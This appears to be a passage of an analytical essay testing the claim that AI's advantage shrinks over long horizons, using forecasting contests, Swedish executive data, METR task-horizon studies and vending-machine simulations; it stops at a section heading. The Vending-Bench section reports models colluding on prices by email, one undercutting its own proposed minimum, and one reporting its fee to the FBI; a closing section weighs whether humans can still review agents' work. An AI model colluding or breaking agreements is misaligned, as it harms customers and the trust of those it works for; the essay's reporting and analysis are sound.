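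All these contests favour questions that resolve quickly. FutureEval's summer questions covered May to August. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's questions are short-term by definition, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest, but its point is correct.

### AI accuracy by horizon

None of these contests has scored AI on questions that took several years to resolve. ForecastBench (2025) eventually will, because it asks for forecasts 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days ahead on each question based on a data series. The superforecasters answered in 2024, so nobody can score their three-year predictions before 2027 or their ten-year predictions before 2034. Asking a current model to predict 2020 as if it were 2010 wouldn't provide this evidence, because its training text describes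 what happened.

The shorter records don't show a simple decline in AI's relative performance as the horizon lengthens. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares language models with prediction markets at different times before an event. Both became more accurate as the event approached. Some of the models beat the market at longer range, but the market did better close to the event because traders reacted faster to breaking news. Even the longer periods in this comparison are short by the standards of strategy.

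*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI on 287 questions, all as of 1 July 2026 and all resolved by that autumn. On about a quarter of them, AI agents did worse on average than someone who always answers 50%. This doesn't necessarily mean they forecast poorly, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 75% to the likelier outcome on every question will also do worse than 50% on about a quarter of them, whenever the less likely outcome happens.

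People have made many longer forecasts, but good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always quotes the historical average can also be well calibrated. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that these events happened about as often as the platforms predicted, apart from systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

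Simulated worlds let researchers test longer horizons without waiting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has AI models predict events in a game-like world of cities, technologies and treasuries, between 30 and 210 turns ahead. It measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Nine leading models averaged 0.205 at the shortest horizon. Their average peaked at 0.287 at an intermediate horizon and was 0.264 at the longest, both worse than always answering 50%.

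*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tests whether generally more capable models make better numerical forecasts in the same simulated world. At the shortest horizon they did, with a correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy, where +1 would mean the two rankings were identical. At the longest horizon the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. They were better at spotting growth and extended it further into the future, and they were badly wrong when it collapsed.

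That is more extreme than anything Barak and Edelman claimed, since the more capable models did worse at long range. The planners in Jiang and colleagues' worlds similarly did worse when they looked too far ahead with a flawed model. But the evidence is fairly weak, with 28 models and a confidence interval for the long-range correlation that runs from −0.72 to −0.02. The mistake also seems avoidable. A forecaster who knew how often growth collapses in such worlds could allow for it, so the models were well below the best possible accuracy.

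To choose between actions, a strategist also needs conditional forecasts, which ordinary forecasting contests don't test, such as what will happen if a company cuts its prices or a government signs a treaty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even conditional questions may not isolate cause and effect. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already failing, its victory will predict a bad economy without causing one.

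### The shape of the curve, and what a tie means

These records support the falling part of Barak and Edelman's picture. On every kind of question with a usable record, accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead, and in detailed weather forecasting it falls to the baseline within weeks. But the rate of decline varies widely with the question. Tetlock's experts took about five years to approach chance on politics, while specialists kept some advantage in forecasts of nuclear proliferation up to 25 years ahead. A planner who can choose which facts to rely on can therefore plan much further ahead than one who needs to know everything.

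The idea that everyone ends up at the same baseline has less support, because Tetlock's experts and the AI models in the simulated world fell below it. This favours Heninger's version of the argument. The remedy may still be easy, since anyone can learn to extend a trend more cautiously or quote a historical average.

The tie between professionals and bots is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would suggest, but it is weak evidence of a shared ceiling. If both teams had reached the best possible forecast, they would have given nearly the same probabilities, and their scores would have been about equal on almost every question. But Wilson says the gap between the teams was small compared with the variation from question to question. The teams evidently disagreed a good deal, and each did better on different questions.

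Forecasters who are equally good but disagree have room to improve. Suppose one says 60% and the other 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.50 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Either way, the 70% forecast beats their average by 0.01. Since the forecasters are equally good, it would beat both of them over many such questions. The best achievable accuracy must therefore be higher than each team's, though perhaps not much higher.

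The timing also suggests that AI was reaching or passing the human level at the time of the summer contest. Its score had risen by about 20 points in a year. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish a plateau from slower progress. Even a lasting plateau would suggest a ceiling only on questions about the next few months, and wouldn't show whether AI or humans are better at forecasting the next decade.

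## Does thinking ability pay less in long-horizon jobs?

Forecasting contests test only part of what a strategist does. Barak and Edelman look for evidence on the rest by studying people whose jobs involve long-range decisions. They reason that if the ability to process information mattered greatly in such jobs, the people who hold them should be exceptionally clever. Judging by Swedish army records, most are clever, but not exceptionally so.

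### The Swedish scores

For decades, Sweden tested nearly every man for military service at about age 18. The cognitive test covered inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial puzzles and technical understanding. The army reported the results on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Two points on the scale correspond to roughly one standard deviation, so a man who scored 7 did better than about 84% of the population.

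In *Who Becomes A Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied the abilities and social backgrounds of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. Barak and Edelman take these averages, which cover only men, from that paper.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
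| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman count politics and running a company as long-horizon work. These jobs pay better than the others in the table, but the people who hold them score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if thinking ability were decisive, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of large companies average only 0.85 standard deviations above it.

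But doctors also fail this test, at 1.2 standard deviations, and nobody concludes that thinking ability matters little in medicine. These scores also couldn't identify a profession drawn from the top 0.1%, because the highest score covers about the top 4% of men. The ranking of the professions is better evidence, although lawyers and the heads of large companies are only a tenth of a point apart.

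### Larger companies have abler executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The study used a second army score, which psychologists gave after interviewing each man about qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

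| Group | Cognitive score | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 |
| Chief executives, assets under 100 million kronor | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| Chief executives, 100 million to 1 billion | 6.60 | 6.67 |
| Chief executives, 1 to 10 billion | 6.84 | 6.93 |
| Chief executives, over 10 billion | 7.16 | 7.36 |
| Physicians | 7.49 | 6.37 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 |

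The heads of the largest companies, those with assets above about $1.3 billion, scored half a point higher than lawyers and about the same as engineers. Running a huge company involves more people and more complex plans than running a small one, so by Barak and Edelman's definition it should be more of a long-horizon job. Among chief executives, then, ability rises with the horizon of the job. (The comparison is less flattering if it includes only professionals who earn about as much as these executives. Such lawyers average 7.24, engineers 7.36 and physicians 7.45.)

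Family control also helps explain the low scores at small companies, since someone who inherits a company hasn't had to compete for the top job on strategic talent. Founders and heirs of family firms made up about 30% of the chief executives in the sample. Founders averaged 5.77 and heirs 5.73, against 6.29 for the heads of companies outside family control.

### Choosing people for several qualities at once

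Commenting on the essay, Christiano called the inference from these scores its weakest point. Executives need several abilities that are only loosely related, so the people with the best overall mix will rarely be the best at any one of them. Experience also matters a great deal, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Another commenter added that very intelligent people are rare, and few of them will also be charismatic and lucky.

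This effect can be large. Suppose job performance is the sum of several unrelated, equally important traits, including thinking ability, and a company always finds the best of 1,000 candidates.

| Number of traits that matter | Winner's average thinking ability, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

With ten traits, the winners are about as clever as the heads of Sweden's largest companies. But an extra standard deviation of thinking ability improves performance by the same amount in every row, so you can't tell how much thinking ability helps in a job from the average score of the people who get it.

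The interview scores suggest that something like this happens in practice. The heads of the largest companies score about a point higher in the interview than physicians, and further above lawyers and engineers. Adams and colleagues calculated the combination of traits that best predicted whether a man would become a chief executive. The interview score received 58% of the weight, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. The median head of a large company scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 95% on the weighted combination.

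The same calculation partly supports Barak and Edelman's view. In the ten-trait job, an AI that was average in the other nine traits would need thinking ability about ten standard deviations above the human mean to match the best of 1,000 people. An AI with superhuman thinking ability could still be an ordinary chief executive if the job depended mostly on other traits, though it might come to excel at some of those too.

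Scarcity explains less than the commenters supposed, at least for the traits the army measured. More than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combination of these traits than the median head of a large company. About 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, while only 148 men ran the largest companies. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest in the study that experience, connections and luck also decide who reaches the top. Science Norway reports that they thought the pressure and uncertainty of the job might put able people off, but in the study they doubt that this could explain so large a surplus.

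That matters for the objection about imperfect selection. Barak and Edelman concede that companies might do better if they all hired cleverer chief executives, but they think it unlikely that companies would pay so much and keep choosing badly. This presumption is reasonable for large companies with professional boards, but it is much weaker for family firms and hardly applies to politics. Barak remarked in the comments that people usually choose political leaders for how well they seem to share the voters' interests, not for their cognitive ability. If so, the scores of mayors and members of parliament mainly reflect what voters want, and are weak evidence about whether a cleverer mayor would govern better.

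### Pay and profits

A more direct test is whether abler executives do better than other executives. Adams and colleagues found that executives with a cognitive score one standard deviation higher were paid about 13% more. Roughly half of this difference was because abler executives ran larger companies.

Adams and colleagues tested whether this benefit levels off among the very able, as Barak and Edelman's argument might suggest. They split the men with the top cognitive score into four groups, each about 1% of the population. Except at the very lowest scores, each step up in ability went with a roughly constant percentage increase in pay, with no obvious flattening at the top. However, all three traits together explained only about 9% of the differences in pay between executives.

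Adams and colleagues followed almost 1,700 executives who had run at least two companies, and estimated how much of each company's results and policies seemed to follow its leader from one company to the next. Cleverer executives took on more debt and made slightly more acquisitions, but their companies' annual operating profits were, if anything, lower, by about 0.8% of assets for each standard deviation of thinking ability. Adams and colleagues suggest that struggling companies may look for abler leaders, which would produce this pattern even if those leaders helped.

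This result supports Barak and Edelman better than the table they chose does, because it concerns what executives achieve instead of who gets hired. The support is still weak, because the association with profits was barely statistically significant, and 18 such comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance.

A small gain from better leadership could also be worth a lot at a large company. The largest companies in the sample had average assets of about 50 billion kronor. A decision that added 0.1% to those assets would be worth 50 million kronor, more than twice the assets of the average company in the smallest group. Economists use this kind of reasoning to explain why large companies compete so hard for slightly better executives.

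### Beyond the human range

All these comparisons are between people. Several commenters objected that people may differ very little in long-range planning compared with the difference between people and a future AI. If so, luck and other factors could outweigh differences in ability among people without limiting what much greater ability would do.

For example, suppose that one standard deviation of ability adds 1 point to a company's performance, while luck typically moves it by 5 points. Ability would explain less than 4% of the differences between companies, and a study of a few hundred executives might not detect it. But if the same relationship held far beyond the human range, a system 20 standard deviations above the mean would add 20 points, four times the typical effect of luck.

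Barak replied that he couldn't rule out a sudden change between an IQ of 140 and 1,000, but saw no evidence for one. He cited universality, the idea from computer science that any computer past a modest threshold of complexity can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Barak and Edelman think human thought passed a similar threshold long ago, so what humanity can do is limited by its total resources, including its computers, rather than by how clever each person is.

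Kosoy answered that two universal computers can differ enormously in speed. A pocket calculator with enough memory could in principle produce tomorrow's weather forecast, but it would not finish in time. This seems right, and the objection doesn't need a sudden change anyway, since a steady gain like the one in the example would be enough. We don't know whether the gain would stay steady. The pay figures show no flattening among people, but going from the cleverest 1% of Swedes to a superhuman machine is a huge extrapolation.

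Edelman agreed with Christiano that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-range planning was very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty. He also said that even if cleverer chief executives perform better, advice from short-horizon AI might fully make up the difference. That is a sensible fallback, but the argument would then depend on a claim about AI advice that the Swedish scores cannot support.

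### How much difference a chief executive makes

Barak and Edelman also doubt that a general talent for leadership exists, or at least that it can be measured and carries over from one job to another, as talent for chess or mathematics does. Their example is Steve Jobs, who succeeded spectacularly at Apple but not at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple. Kosoy objected that a mathematician can also prove one brilliant theorem and then get nowhere on another. Records of executives who change companies might settle the question in a way that individual cases can't.

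In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from one company to another. If companies consistently borrow more under one manager than under other leaders, the manager is probably part of the reason. Bertrand and Schoar found such differences in investment, finance and organisation, and managers' styles were related to their companies' performance. Leaders do seem to bring something of their own to each company, contrary to the impression the Jobs example leaves.

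But managers don't move at random. A company that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expansion, and the new manager gets the credit for a change that was coming anyway. In *Managers with and without style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied companies that lost their chief executives for reasons such as death or illness, and found no unusually large changes in company policy afterwards. However, Adams and colleagues cite research on chief executives' hospital stays as evidence that leaders do affect their companies.

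Chance is another problem. Many studies divide the variation in company profits into parts attributed to the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Markus Fitza argued in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* (2014) that much of the chief executive's part could be luck. If profits varied entirely at random from year to year and every chief executive served four years, some would have better averages than others because good and bad years wouldn't cancel exactly in so short a period. Differences between their averages would account for about a quarter of all the variation in profits, even though none of them had any effect. Quigley and Graffin replied in 2017 that the real effect was still much larger than chance would produce.

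Most of this research measures performance by return on assets, which records a single year's profit. A chief executive who spends heavily on a factory that will pay off in ten years looks bad by this measure. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*, therefore also examine the market value of companies, which reflects what investors expect in later years. However, *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2023) reports that managers differ in how strongly they expose their companies to swings in the whole market, and that greater exposure goes with higher stock returns. Some leaders who appear gifted by market measures may simply have taken more risk during good years.

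So it is still uncertain how much chief executives matter. Even a large effect would not settle whether intelligence helps, because a leader might make a difference through contacts, energy or skill at choosing deputies. The effect might also be small because nobody can do much to steer a large company, as Barak and Edelman's argument implies, or because companies choose among candidates who are about equally good.

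### AI in the chief executive's seat

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving a person and an AI the same company to run. In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o compete in a simulation of the car industry. The model outperformed most of the people, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with shocks such as a collapse in demand.

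This kind of weakness can reverse a ranking as the horizon gets longer. Suppose an AI earns 12 units a quarter and a human manager earns 10, but each quarter brings a 5% chance of a shock that ends the AI's job and not the human's. Over one year, the AI earns about 42 units on average and the human 40, so a one-year evaluation would favor the AI. Over ten years, the AI averages about 199 and the human 400.

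This fits Barak and Edelman's view that the advantage fades, but not their explanation. GPT-4o could have survived the shock without predicting it if it had kept enough cash in reserve. Developers might be able to train a model to do this by exposing it to many simulated crises. The failure is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4o played than of a limit on what strategy can achieve.

The experiment also compared the model with people who had no AI help, whereas Barak and Edelman expect human executives to have AI advisers. A simulation with fixed rules also cannot reproduce regulators, unions or a rival who invents something new. GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, and later tests in which AI agents run small businesses for long periods involve simpler decisions than a car manufacturer's. Still, the simulation shows that a model can outperform people on most measures and lose the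 job anyway, so tests of AI executives need to run long enough to include a few disasters.

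## Does AI's lead shrink as tasks get longer?

A comparison of AI agents and people in late 2024 suggested that AI's lead shrinks as tasks get longer. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave both the same seven problems in machine-learning research, such as writing a faster routine for a graphics chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. An attempt scored 0 if it was no better than the starting code and 1 if it matched a strong solution prepared beforehand.

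| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

This looks like Barak and Edelman's pattern within a working week, but the 32 hours were divided into separate attempts. The human figure is the best of several eight-hour attempts, and the agent figure is the best of many much shorter runs. Each new run started from scratch, so the agents couldn't build on what they had learned in earlier runs. They could also write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helps most when there are only two hours.

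The agents fell behind because they used extra time badly, not because the problems were unpredictable in the way that markets and elections are. Better models can overcome that kind of weakness, and they largely have. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

### The growth of task horizons

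To estimate an agent's task horizon, METR's researchers typically run the agent six times on each task and fit the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's task horizon at a 50% success rate and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, which is roughly right for some early models, an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

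Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, had described the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not arrived by November. If that pace continues, the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

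### Weak points in the measure

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks (*How to game the METR plot*). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates are uncertain partly because METR had few very long tasks and, for many of those, had to guess how long a person would need. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

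*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, treating the time people take on each task as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, because METR's usual method averages only the successful attempts and so makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

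A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff delegated to agents, grouped by how long each would have taken a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate of 46% implies a task horizon of a little under three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Some of the improvement may also have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models.

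*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is far wider. An extrapolation from METR's data gives the leading models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the instructions are wrong. If 15% of delegated tasks were like this, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 21% were, it could never get there. Naam discusses this objection in a reply to critics. It probably explains some of the gap, but real work also seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. When Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on its own staff's work, none of them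 met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Naam's figures and OpenAI's also suggest that length is only part of the difficulty. If OpenAI's agents fail on a fifth of 12-minute tasks and about half of three-hour tasks, they are less than three times as likely to fail on a task 15 times longer.

### A constant risk of failure

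The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

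An agent with a horizon of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Even an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data fairly well, but it fits later figures less well. Tasks in OpenAI's longer category take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so with a constant risk of failure, the success rate on the longer tasks should be the square of the rate on the shorter ones.

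| Month in 2026 | Actual rate, 2–4 hours | Predicted rate for 4–8 hours, constant risk | Predicted rate for 4–8 hours, METR's curve with b = 1 | Actual rate, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 30% | 35% |

Success rates fell much more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed in all six on another third. If GPT-5 failed only through random slips, it would have had a roughly even chance on each of these tasks and would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one in 64.

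Ord's model and METR's curve are compatible if each task has its own constant risk of failure. If those risks are exponentially distributed across tasks, the average success rate follows METR's curve exactly, with b equal to 1. An agent may therefore fail a long task because it met something it can't do, rather than because it worked for too long.

### Small gains in accuracy

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

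steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets an AI complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Progress can therefore seem to level off on short questions while continuing rapidly on long tasks.

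The formula also shows when a lead would shrink. Suppose an AI completes 99.9% of steps without leaving an uncorrected mistake, and a person completes 99%. On a 10-step task the AI succeeds 99% of the time and the person 90%. On a 100-step task the figures are 90% and 37%, and on a 1,000-step task they are 37% and almost zero. The AI's lead grows with length at first, then shrinks as the task becomes too long for either of them. If the person is the one who leaves fewer uncorrected mistakes, the figures are reversed, and an AI that seems nearly as good on 10-step tasks will almost always fail on 1,000-step ones.

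### Catching mistakes

People often make mistakes and still finish long projects because they notice and fix most of them. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixed nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand would leave an unrepaired error, and the agent would have about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. In METR's data, Ord found that people's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant risk of failure would imply, possibly because people were better at recovering from mistakes.

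Sinha and colleagues found that models could make more mistakes because they had already made some. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to look up a few words at a time and keep a running total. The task required no planning or new knowledge, but accuracy per step still fell as it went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in a model's record of its earlier work, the model made more errors of its own, and using a larger model did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

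Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is easier in software than in most work, because a crash shows at once that something is wrong and an agent can keep trying until the program works. It is harder in research, where there is no such immediate sign that an idea is weak.

METR's November tests included some work of this second kind. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary. But so far, the evidence that agents correct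 themselves well comes mostly from work with quick, clear feedback.

### A year of running a shop

Some tests run for much longer than a coding task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a small daily fee and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model finished with more than $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. Some misread a delivery date and then tried to sell stock that hadn't arrived, and one reported its daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so forgetting doesn't fully explain them.

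A harder version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs's estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, far more than the best models have made. In the latest published test, from August 2026, three models ran competing machines on the same San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also began coordinating prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

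That balance is about 18% of the $63,000 estimated for a human strategy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competition takes customers from every machine, and no person earned the $63,000 in a real trial. Still, the gap is so large that AI probably has no lead over a capable shopkeeper in this game.

Real shops can be harder still. Futurism describes an earlier experiment in which an AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

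The test mostly measures whether an agent can do the same fairly simple job several hundred times without losing track of what it is doing. A simulated shopkeeper can see each day what sold and how much cash is left, and then change its orders or prices. An agent that overpays its suppliers loses money every week, so it can finish the year far behind without having made a single long-range decision. These results therefore don't show AI losing an advantage because the future is unpredictable.

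### Persistence and foresight

Translating a very long novel might take three years. The translator has to remember how a character spoke 800 pages earlier, but the book doesn't change in that time or depend on outside events such as elections. This task has a long horizon and requires persistence. A publisher might take only an afternoon to choose a novel that readers will want in three years, so that task has a short horizon but requires foresight.

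METR's tasks and Vending-Bench resemble the translation because their rules stay the same and agents can check their work as they go. Barak and Edelman's claim is about problems like the publisher's, in which other people's unpredictable choices decide the outcome.

Task horizons and prediction horizons also grow differently as errors shrink. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long, but a weather forecaster whose starting error is a tenth as large gains only a few days. So task horizons in software can keep multiplying while the prediction horizon for world affairs barely moves. An AI with a task horizon of a working year in 2028 could presumably write a huge program without supervision, but that wouldn't show that it could predict well which programs people will want in 2038.

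Long software projects test a little foresight. A programmer who chooses the wrong database in the first week may have to rewrite everything in the tenth. But an experienced engineer can usually foresee that problem, because it follows from the design rather than from what strangers decide to do.

Growing task horizons remove one practical obstacle to long-horizon AI, since an AI that lost track of its aims after an hour could hardly carry out a plan lasting years. They also make replanning more dangerous, because a system that replans has to keep going through many rounds. This evidence doesn't contradict Barak and Edelman, who granted from the start that somebody would build AI able to carry out strategies over years.

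### Barak's forecast about long-running AI

In the 2022 comments on the essay, Barak predicted that AI working for long periods would be built from short steps that people could read and understand. People can now check this prediction. At the time, language models mostly answered one question at a time, and nobody had built a useful agent that could work alone for a day.

He was largely right about the design. Today's agents typically write out some reasoning, take an action such as running a program, read the result and continue. People still make many of the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

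But AI models can do increasingly long steps without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it writes no reasoning. Before that model came out, the median forecast from the same set of tests was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. If these lengths can simply be added together, a 27-hour task still contains about forty 40-minute steps, so most long work probably still depends on written reasoning. However, an unwritten step that would take a person 40 minutes of thought is much harder to check than one that would take 40 seconds.

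Even when every step is readable, agents can produce too much work for people to review. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. No researcher could read all of that and do anything else, so people have to rely on summaries, automatic checks or other AI systems. Barak's forecast has held up well as a description of how agents work, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because his argument depends on people being able to follow an AI's progress in practice.

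## Do short-range wins add up to lasting power?

The gambler's-ruin calculation assumed that whoever wins a round keeps the stake, but in real contests the winner may gain nothing that lasts. An army can take a hill, leave, and find the enemy back on it within weeks, and a company can invent a product that its rivals copy the next year. Whether an AI can gain power by winning a series of short contests therefore depends a good deal on whether it keeps what it wins.

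### Battles and wars

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the use of armed forces in battle and strategy as the use of battles to achieve the purpose of the war. An army can excel at tactics and still fail at strategy.

The best-known example is the United States in Vietnam. American forces won nearly all their large battles against North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong. About 58,000 Americans died, while Vietnam's government later estimated that about 1.1 million fighters on its side had died. Yet the Americans withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam's army took Saigon two years later. In *On Strategy* (1982), the American colonel Harry Summers recalls telling a North Vietnamese colonel that the communists had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The North Vietnamese colonel replied that this might be so, but it was also irrelevant.

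American commanders had hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. But some 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. Pentagon analysts also found that the communists started most of the firefights, so when their losses grew too heavy, they could hold back until they recovered. American troops also gave up ground they had fought to capture. In May 1969, about 70 of them died in a ten-day battle to take a mountain they nicknamed Hamburger Hill, and American forces left it the following month.

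A lost battle could even help the loser. In the Tet offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities, lost tens of thousands of fighters and held almost nothing. But American officials had been telling voters that the war was going well, and the scale of the attack made this hard to believe. By the end of March, President Johnson had restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and dropped out of the presidential election.

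Barak and Edelman expect people to pursue long-term goals using measures they can check in the short term. In Vietnam, the Americans had such a measure, the count of enemy dead, and it kept rising while the war went badly. A much more skilful army would have raised the count further without necessarily coming closer to victory. Some historians read the war differently, including Lewis Sorley, who argues in *A Better War* (1999) that the Americans and South Vietnamese had largely won the fighting by the early 1970s, and that the South fell because Congress cut its aid. Even on that account, those victories depended on continued American aid to last.

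### A conquest that paid for itself

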